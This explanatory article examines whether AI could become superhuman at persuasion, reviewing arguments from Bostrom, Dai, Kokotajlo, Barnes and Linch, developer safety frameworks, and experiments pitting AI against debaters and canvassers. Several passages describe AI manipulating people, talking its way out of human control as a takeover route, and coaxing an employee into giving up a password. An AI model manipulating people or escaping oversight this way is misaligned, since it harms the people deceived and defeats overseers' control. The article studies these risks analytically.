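# Could AI Become Superhuman at Persuasion and Outrun Human Defenses?

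## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Superhuman AI persuasion is a possible future ability of artificial intelligence (AI) to change what people believe, want or do more effectively than the best human persuaders can. The idea is older than today's chatbots, but its best-known statement comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. On 25 October 2023, Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

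Altman's sentence contains two claims. The ability claim is that AI can become clearly better at persuasion than the best humans. The timing claim is that this will happen before AI surpasses humans in general. People who worry about his sentence usually add a defense claim, that people and institutions will not adapt fast enough to protect themselves. Altman himself wrote only that "some very strange outcomes" might follow, and Fox News noted at the time that he did not elaborate.

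Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. If AI becomes a superhuman persuader only when it is also a superhuman planner, hacker and scientist, persuasion will be one worry among many. If it becomes one before it gains those other abilities, people might still learn to distrust unfamiliar chatbots or use software to filter what reaches them. And defenses could fail against AI that is no more persuasive than a competent salesperson, because it could talk to everyone at once.

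People still make the claim, and others dispute it. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) puts Altman's post alongside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk predicted that "super persuasive super intelligences" would overpower many people, perhaps including Musk himself. Musk was describing AI that is already superintelligent, so he made the ability claim but not the timing claim. Tadepalli doubts that even the persuasion AI has already shown in experiments translates into influence outside them.

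### From Bostrom to Linch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made persuasion part of the theory of AI risk in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide from the same year, Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategizing and "social manipulation". An AI with the power of social manipulation could talk its way out of human control, win supporters and persuade people to act as it wanted.

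Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. His order of events also differs from Altman's. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI first becomes good at improving its own intelligence and gains any other powers it lacks along the way, so persuasion need not come early. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to inferring power from intelligence. Bostrom had compared the gap between a supercomputer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

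Much of the defense claim goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. Dai imagined a system that takes any conclusion and a target audience and returns the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. People could then hardly join a discussion without putting their values at risk. Dai expected defenders to struggle because a manipulator can check whether the target was persuaded, which gives an AI a signal to learn from. But a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that. Dai also worried that well-meaning AI might answer a sincere moral question with an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

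Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued for the timing claim in *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay that opens with Dai's imagined argument machine. The tools he had in mind included extensions of the focus groups and message tests that political campaigns already run, systems that select the news people see, chatbots trained to persuade, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to try next. Most of these already existed in weak form. Persuading people does not require AI that matches humans at every task, so the tools could improve a great deal before such AI arrived. Kokotajlo thought even a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

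Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation, and his forecast was milder than his scenarios. He thought the balance might tip heavily toward persuaders, partly because AI tools would get faster feedback than past propagandists did. But he expected progress to be slow and gradual, with defenses improving too, and he predicted some but not massive decline in society's collective ability to work out what is true. He gave 5% credence to the idea that this problem might matter more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

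In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) estimated the chances that different kinds of persuasive AI would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, who works in the same field. Once AI could plan this way, she reasoned, a hostile AI would use manipulation as just one tool for gaining power, and persuasion would no longer deserve separate attention. She gave a 15% chance to "highly competent persuasion" arriving that early, meaning roughly an AI that half of the people who talk to it come to trust above other sources. She gave 30% each to an AI companion with the influence of an opinionated partner and an AI assistant that people rely on for advice and news.

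Barnes called these "very made-up numbers", and they do not translate directly into odds on Altman's prediction. They are estimates of what a well-funded effort could build, not of whether anyone would build it. Her threshold for high competence also concerns winning trust and does not require the AI to outdo the best human. Still, although Barnes took the danger seriously, she thought its most dramatic form would probably not arrive in time to matter.

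Barnes's reasons for doubt were partly evolutionary. Ancestral humans who were easy to manipulate would have been at a disadvantage, so easy ways to manipulate people should be rare. She also noted that attempts at mind control such as the CIA's MKUltra program had little success, and that political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects if any. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But she pointed out that human persuaders have very little time for each person. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, and an AI that someone talks to every day might have that kind of influence without any superhuman ability. She judged the persuasion problem, considered separately from alignment, to be perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios of alignment failure.

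The most recent full statement of the case is by Linch, a writer for the research organization Forethought. In December 2026 Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, set it out in five steps:

1. AI persuasion is well within the human range today.
2. It can go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future.
3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.
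4. Even without a takeover it could be catastrophic, for example by spreading false beliefs or by entrenching preferences that people would have dropped on better reflection.
5. People should do much more to reduce and counteract it.

Linch counts AI as superhuman at persuasion if it is meaningfully better than the best humans on several important dimensions. This bar is far below Bostrom's and requires no hypnotic powers. The five steps include no separate argument that defenses will fail, although the call for action assumes that the present ones are not enough. Most of the essay was written before a November 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In a note added afterwards, Linch considers it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will come before fully automated AI research. This change doesn't require evidence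 that AI is less persuasive than expected, because the claim compares progress in persuasion with progress in automating AI research, and the latter has jumped.

### Three supposed advantages

The case for the ability claim rests mainly on three things AI might do better than people: hold a conversation, test messages, and model the target's psychology. Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence* that an AI does not tire or lose patience, so it can talk for as long as the other person likes and check in again whenever that would help. It can also write many candidate replies and choose the one most likely to persuade. And it can tailor its approach to one person using what it knows about them and what it has learned from conversations with many others, perhaps more than any human professional has ever had. The paper also notes that an AI is handicapped by its lack of body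 language and firsthand experience, and by many people's distrust of new technology, although some people may trust a machine more than a person.

### Persuasion, manipulation and what changes in the target

Persuasion means deliberately changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, honest or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation separately. Linch uses "persuasion" as shorthand for manipulation and social influence in general. A wide sense that covers both honest and dishonest means is more convenient for comparing AI with humans, since human persuaders mix the two. But it makes "superhuman persuasion" sound more sinister than it needs to.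 Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that an AI could surpass every human persuader honestly, by being extremely good at finding actions that benefit both sides and showing people the evidence.

The word "deliberately" excludes unintended influence, which some of the same people also fear. Burtell and Woodside do not require intent, and their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had not intended to convince him. Altman has moved in this direction too. Accidental AI persuasion worries him more than an intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

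A persuader can change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behavior. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that a new tax would raise rents. An attitude is being for or against something, such as the tax itself. Behavior is what the person does, such as voting or giving money. A change in one often doesn't carry over to the next. Someone can accept that the tax would raise rents and still favor it, or turn against the tax and still stay home on election day. What people profess can also differ from what they sincerely believe. Barnes points out that many beliefs that seem absurd may work as signals of loyalty to a group. Such beliefs are probably easier to change, and changing them matters less.

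### How an experiment measures persuasion

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from randomized experiments, and many of them share a basic design. The first study in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran the project. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired each participant with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal in a text conversation. The typical conversation ran to six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the proposal again.

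A control group is necessary because ratings can change for reasons other than persuasion. Some people answer differently the second time because they have thought about the question. In this study, the control participants also had a conversation, but with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations, so any difference in their later ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the persuasion.

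The persuasive effect is the average shift compared with the control group, in percentage points (pp). Suppose 100 people talk to a persuader, 100 others have the neutral chat, and both groups start with an average rating of 50. Afterwards the first group averages 57 and the control group 52. The persuader's group rose by 7 points, but it would have risen by 2 without the persuader, so the effect is 57 − 52 = 5 pp.

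A 5 pp effect on attitudes is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 5 points, in which case a person who started at 30 is now at 35 and still opposed. Or ten people in a hundred may have moved from 30 to 80, going from opposing the proposal to supporting it, while the other ninety did not move at all. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, the effect is a difference in the number of people. If 10% of the control group sign and 15% of the group exposed to the persuader do, the 5 pp effect means five extra signatures per hundred people, or 50% more than in the control group.

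Hackenburg and colleagues recruited ordinary members of the British public online to act as persuaders. Their average effect was 4.7 pp, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 6.1 pp, which reflects the uncertainty from sampling a limited number of people. So an untrained person can achieve an effect of roughly 5 pp in a quarter of an hour with someone who has agreed to take part. Researchers compare two persuaders by subtracting one effect from the other. If an AI's effect is 10 pp relative to the control group and a human's is 5 pp, the AI's advantage is 5 pp.

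A rating taken right after a conversation is easy to collect but shows little about whether the change will last or whether the person will act on it. Researchers can ask the same question again weeks later, or measure behavior directly, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in another study by counting real donations to the charity Save the Children. The defense claim is harder to test with this design because a participant who meets a persuasive AI once has had no chance to grow wary of it. Even a very large effect would not show how people will respond after years of living with such systems.

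## What would count as superhuman persuasion?

An experiment can show that an AI moved people by 10 percentage points and a human by 5, but whether this makes the AI superhuman depends on what the word means. Some people use it for an AI that does somewhat better than a professional at one narrow task, such as asking strangers for a small donation. Others mean an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and an AI could fit the first description without coming close to this one.

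### What a test has to specify

A test of superhuman persuasion needs human opponents, whose skill varies widely. Hackenburg and colleagues used five groups: randomly chosen laypeople, laypeople who had done well in a selection tournament, professional canvassers, elite debaters, and some of the same debaters after about eight hours of extra coaching. An AI might beat the first group easily and the last only narrowly, if at all. The setting matters too, since a politician who is excellent at persuading a crowd in person may be ordinary when typing to a stranger.

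No human is best at every kind of persuasion, so a definition of superhuman persuasion also has to specify the task. An AI could write better fundraising messages than anyone alive and still lose to an average diplomat in a negotiation. Calling it superhuman without naming the task suggests a general ability that nobody has measured.

Persuasion also depends on whether the target is willing to listen. People in experiments have agreed to a conversation, usually for pay, but elsewhere they can close the window. Suppose an AI persuades 40% of the people who talk to it, but only 5% of those it approaches agree to talk. It persuades 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% of the people it approaches. A human who persuades 10% of listeners, but gets half of the people they approach to listen, persuades 5%. The AI is four times as persuasive among people who listen, but less than half as persuasive overall.

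The time available can also reverse a ranking. An AI that beats every human in a fifteen-minute chat may have far less influence than a friend of ten years. How long the change lasts is a separate matter, and it depends on more than the impression one conversation makes. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes points out that a persuader doesn't need to convince someone permanently if the target comes to trust the persuader above other advisers and returns before the effect wears off. An experiment with one conversation and a follow-up survey would miss this.

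The outcome can be a rating on a scale, an act that requires some sacrifice, or an act against the target's own interest. Ordinary fraud meets the last standard, since people who send their savings to a swindler act against their interest while believing the opposite. Human swindlers do this regularly, but they can't succeed with almost everyone. A demanding definition therefore also has to specify what share of people the persuader must move.

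### Published definitions

No published definition settles all of these points. Some definitions come from individual writers. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) divides persuasive ability into four tiers, and Barnes (2021) proposed a test for what she called highly competent persuasion. Others come from organizations that need to decide which AI systems are dangerous. OpenAI (2023) set four levels of persuasion risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the wording below comes from the April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026).

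According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for these developers, quotes the definition of harmful manipulation.

| Definition | Human comparator | What must happen to the target | Share of people | Status |
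|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linch, four tiers | Median human; median professional at the task; best humans at the task; meaningfully better than those on several dimensions | Any change in beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity that serves the persuader | Not fixed | Proposed October 2026, repeated in December |
| Barnes, highly competent persuasion | None | After a warning that the AI may lie and fake evidence, the person trusts it above other sources for at least a few days | About half | Proposed in a 2021 essay |
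| OpenAI, High | A "country-wide change agent" | Persuasion with comparable effect | Not fixed | Removed April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | The person acts on a belief that goes against their natural interest | "Almost anyone" | Removed April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation level 1 | None; the baseline is a world without generative AI | Substantial, systematic change in beliefs and behavior in high-stakes contexts, with severe harm to be expected | Not fixed | Current, labelled exploratory |
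| EU code, quoted by METR | None | Strategic distortion of the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Not fixed | Current; a risk to assess, with no threshold |

OpenAI reserved the word "superhuman" for its Critical level, while Linch sets a much lower threshold. An AI that was clearly more persuasive than the best politicians and negotiators, but still failed to persuade most people, would be superhuman by Linch's definition but below OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or lower on this scale after safeguards, and could continue to develop only those that scored High or lower. Medium meant about as persuasive as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical person.

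Barnes's test is strict because the target has heard the warning and can stop talking at any time. But a very charismatic person with unlimited time and convincing forgeries might also pass it. Barnes counted her AI companion and AI assistant as only moderately competent persuaders, although even they would need a great deal of influence to pass their tests. The assistant passes if half of its users let it filter their news and rely on it more than on their friends for answers they cannot check.

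OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company tracks a risk most closely only if it meets five criteria: there must be a plausible route to the harm, the ability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones they fail, and that many of them require society-wide solutions. The definition of severity may be part of the explanation, since a manipulated election could do great damage without causing deaths or measurable economic losses.

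OpenAI said it would still deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. OpenAI's stated reason for the removal concerned the type of harm, so the removal is not evidence that its models were unpersuasive.

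OpenAI later returned to the topic under the name "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI defines three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. METR's August 2025 template also leaves the manipulation tier blank, with a note that developers should define a measurable one.

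Google DeepMind has filled the gap with a threshold based on consequences. An AI no more persuasive than an average salesperson could in principle reach it by talking to enough people about something important, while a highly persuasive AI could fall short if it could only change minds on trivial matters. Google DeepMind recommends protecting such a model against theft as strongly as one with dangerous biological or cyber abilities. It argues against more burdensome measures partly because it considers social defenses against large-scale misuse viable, which is close to the opposite of the defense claim. In a later study, Google DeepMind (2026) also distinguished how well an AI's manipulation works (efficacy) from how readily it manipulates (propensity).

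### One result, three verdicts

In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, though Linch notes that the canvassers were asking for only fractions of a pound. It is unclear whether this result makes the AI superhuman.

If superhuman means better than the median professional at the task, an AI has already met the standard. It did better than canvassers from a fundraising firm at something close to their job, although the canvassers had to do it by text.

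The result does not settle whether AI is superhuman at persuasion by Linch's standard. The experiment covered one task, while Linch asks for several dimensions. The 18 canvassers who took part also probably did not include the world's best fundraiser. A threefold advantage might beat that person too, but this depends on how much better the best fundraisers are than ordinary professionals, which the experiment did not measure.

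This would not count as superhuman persuasion by OpenAI's Critical standard. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly against anyone's natural interest. A ratio also doesn't show how close the AI came to persuading everyone. An AI three times as persuasive as canvassers would get 3 extra people in 100 to give if the canvassers got 1, and 90 if they got 30. Only 90 would be near "almost anyone", and even then only for a trivial sacrifice.

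People who agree about the experiments can still disagree about whether to call AI superhuman. In December 2026 Linch placed current AI between the professional and peak human tiers in laboratory settings, and between the median human and the median professional outside them. Linch expects that most researchers who run such experiments would give more weight to the laboratory results and already call AI weakly superhuman.

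### The charge of equivocation

This vagueness lets people argue for one claim with evidence about another. Someone who is worried can cite an experiment in which AI beats professional fundraisers, call the AI superhuman, and go on to discuss AI that talks its guards into releasing it. A skeptic can point out that nobody has found a reliable way to control minds, and conclude that AI will never be much more persuasive than a good salesperson. In both arguments, the meaning of "superhuman persuasion" changes between the evidence and the conclusion. Beating fundraisers doesn't show that an AI could talk anyone into anything, and an AI might still outsell a salesperson even if it can't control minds.

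Linch tries to avoid the problem by disavowing the strongest version of the claim and worrying instead about an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Sam Altman at corporate politics. This claim is much more believable, but it still goes well beyond the experiments, which support it only to the extent that success in a short text chat predicts success in a campaign or a boardroom.

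Definitions of superhuman persuasion differ in which means they include, as well as in how strong the persuasion must be. Linch counts lying, emotional pressure and changing what people expect others to do, but excludes simple payment and crude coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun. Some people also include blackmail and bribery. A broad enough definition makes superhuman persuasion easy to believe in, but it also makes polite conversations about government policy even weaker evidence for it.

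Defenders of the modest claim can reply that an AI doesn't need to be irresistible to be dangerous. OpenAI's 2023 framework rested on this idea. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, but an AI can produce persuasive content up to its own level of ability at almost no cost. OpenAI compared even a model rated Medium to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce that could help with scams, marketing and political campaigns.

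An AI with limited persuasive skill can make up for it by trying many people. Suppose an AI needs one employee of a company to give it a password. A human con artist would succeed with 1 employee in 100, and the AI is three times as good, so it succeeds with 3 in 100. It will almost certainly fail with any single employee. But if it approaches 100 of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. An AI no better than the con artist would still have a 63% chance, so most of the danger in this example comes from the number of attempts.

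This calculation assumes that employees decide independently and that nobody raises the alarm. If one refusal in ten instead leads to a report that ends the whole attempt, the AI must get a yes before anyone reports it. At each approach, the better AI has a 3% chance of a yes and a 9.7% chance of a report, so it succeeds with probability 3 / (3 + 9.7), or about 24%. The weaker AI succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. This modest defense makes both AIs much less dangerous, but it also makes the difference in skill more important.

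So the reply is sound, but it changes what its defenders have to prove. If the danger comes mainly from scale, an AI as persuasive as an ordinary professional may already be dangerous, and the most important evidence is about how many people it can reach and who will notice. Being modestly more persuasive than humans would also help an AI little in scenarios that depend on one particular person, such as a head of government, who can simply say no.

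### A prediction about self-interest

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the skeptical, testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted the same for forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave AI a lot of room to pull ahead.

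Scott Alexander, a writer and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that human abilities did not evolve under pressure to reach their limit. Nothing on the African savanna, for example, rewarded people for making the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they do not regard human ability as biologically fixed, because people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve. They focus on forecasting, arguing that trained teams with fairly simple software can already predict almost as well as the data allow. That argument does not establish whether persuasion has a similar limit.

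Their view of human ability also affects what would refute their predictions. The prediction about forecasting allows the humans to work in teams and use simple automated tools, and the one about persuasion presumably does too. A fair test would then compare AI with a trained team using software, which is harder to beat than one canvasser working alone. It would also have to distinguish simple tools from an AI that writes the humans' messages for them. Otherwise, any advance in AI could help both sides equally, and the prediction could never be proved wrong.

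The donation experiment does not settle the matter, because people who give money to a children's charity may be doing exactly what they want. A better test would make it clear what is in participants' interest. Researchers could offer them a choice between two payments, explain the rules, and have the persuader argue for the smaller one. The sums would have to be small, because it would be irresponsible to let an AI talk people out of their savings. If AI persuaded clearly more people to take the smaller payment than a trained team did, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, at least for small sums. A tie would be weaker evidence for the prediction, because they set no date and a later AI might still outperform the team.

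## Do AI systems already out-persuade skilled humans?

Until 2025, most evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the standard deviation is 25 points on a 0–100 scale, AI's advantage is half a point. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09 standard deviations, so the difference could not be distinguished from zero.

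About three quarters of the variation among the 12 comparisons in this average reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the comparisons tested a single written message, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old models at the time. The average is therefore weak evidence about conversations with newer AI. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, topic and format together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But this analysis deserves little trust, because it estimated six quantities from 12 data points and implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor GPT-4.

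AI was already more persuasive than humans in one of the seven studies. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz with ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

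Quiz takers chose the answer they were steered toward 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. Claude's lead was about 3 points when it argued for the right answer and 10 points when it argued for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy was 62% on questions where a human tried to mislead the quiz taker and 55% where Claude did.

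The result was less general than the paper's title suggests. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, although it misled people more often. Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last, mainly because people became less willing to follow it to wrong answers. The human persuaders were motivated, but they were ordinary online participants who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Schoenegger and colleagues did not test AI against expert persuaders.

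### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues gave humans a much better chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. All four were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the three experiments on attitudes, the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier experiment with 19 models. Nobody told the targets whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

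To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public argued in 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main study. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which British policy proposals to argue for, and every other group had to use the same ones. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

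Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the ratio of their effect to the AI's. Debaters' bonuses averaged about £8.50 per conversation, compared with the £15 they would have earned by matching the AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
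|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

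AI beat every group, and each lead is well outside the margin of error of about ±1.5 pp. Skill made a modest difference among the humans. The debaters were 3.6 pp more persuasive than random members of the public, and AI was 4.6 pp more persuasive than the debaters. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners despite their experience, perhaps because they had gained most of it in person rather than by text.

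The coaching was unusually thorough. Debaters could practice against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the target, and what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could be chance. Compared only with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after it. (The 4.6 pp in the table compares them with AI across all three attitude experiments.)

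A group average could hide a few people who were better than AI. To check this, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, since the coached debaters count twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 percentage points, below AI's average of 13.9 percentage points in those experiments.

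These individual estimates are rough. A typical random layperson held only eight conversations and a coached debater about 25, so a lucky run could make an average persuader look exceptional. The researchers corrected for this by pulling each estimate toward the group's average. Without the correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if every human had been exactly as good as AI. So there is no sign that any participant was better than AI, though the experiments can't rule out that a rare talent who didn't take part would be.

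AI also led on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was larger among people who initially supported the proposal less, at 8.7 pp for someone at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 pp for someone at the 75th. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale, but people who disagree are usually the ones a campaign most needs to persuade.

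### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, targets could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the humans were raising money for a familiar cause. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). People who talked to AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give, and those who gave donated more. Participants also rated AI higher on empathy, so the canvassers do not seem to have had an advantage in warmth that the donations didn't reflect.

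These figures come from the November 2026 version of the paper. The lead was 10.8 pence in an earlier version, which is the figure Jack Clark reported in June in *Import AI 462*, along with the description "nearly 3x more effective". The newer ratio is slightly above three, but it is much less certain than the difference in pence because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

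The stakes were very low, since participants were deciding what to do with £1 they had just received. AppcoUK's past donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36.50 each. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants donated.

### Why AI won

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was throughput, the amount of text a persuader produces in a given time. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 in less than a second. Over six exchanges, that comes to roughly 1,800 words from the AI and 320 from a debater.

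To find out whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an AI that had to write like a human. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and told it to keep them to about the length of a debater's. The models didn't keep to word limits well, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the replies averaged the intended 55 words.

The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when it was slowed down in this way (difference 0.0 pp, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The unconstrained AI, tested at the same time on targets from the same pool, remained 4.2 pp ahead of the slowed one.

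The researchers think throughput matters mainly because it lets AI present more information. They used software to pick out each fact-checkable claim and check it on the web. Claim density, the number of such claims per conversation, fell from about 37 for the normal AI to about 12 for the slowed one. Targets also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the slowed AI seemed more human than the normal one.

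Claim density also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effects across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. When the researchers adjusted for it, the difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans became too small to distinguish from zero. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so length alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the target's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 percentage points. The persuaders chose their own strategies, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. For example, someone may turn to stories because they have run out of facts.

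### What the experiment does not establish about causes

The slowed AI is good evidence that throughput causes at least part of the advantage, because targets were randomly assigned to it. But the researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The slower pace could also have hurt the AI for reasons unrelated to information. Waiting a minute and a half for two or three sentences is dull, and bored people may be harder to persuade.

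The evidence about claims is weaker still, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Persuaders who made more claims probably differed in other ways too, and may have answered more of the target's objections or sounded more expert. Causation could also run partly in the other direction, since an interested target who asks many questions would draw out more claims and be easier to persuade.

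In the paper's data, persuasiveness seems to depend on more than the number of claims. Coaching added 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about three claims to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12, yet it was no more persuasive than they were. If each additional claim helped equally whoever made it, the AI should have been more persuasive. Human persuaders may have got more out of each claim, perhaps by choosing it better or adding something that the software did not count. The statistical analysis gives this slight support. With the slowed AI included, humans were an estimated 1.4 percentage points more persuasive than AI at the same claim density, although the confidence interval just includes zero.

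Even if claims cause persuasion, it is unclear how. Each one might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without thinking much about any of them. A direct test would keep the length and timing of replies the same and vary only the number of claims.

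Style may also matter. Schoenegger and colleagues found that Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", than human persuaders did, and that this statistically explained part of its advantage. The number of words it used did not reliably explain the advantage. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI used fewer words of certainty than the humans and was still more persuasive. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where the target has at most three minutes per question and may have no idea of the answer, than in a longer discussion of public policy. Neither study isolated a single feature that makes AI persuasive.

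### False claims worked too

AI's success might seem reassuring if it comes from providing more facts. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, called the finding "good news for human reasonableness". He argued that persuasion that relies on evidence can only go as far as the evidence allows, and that AI could leave citizens better informed.

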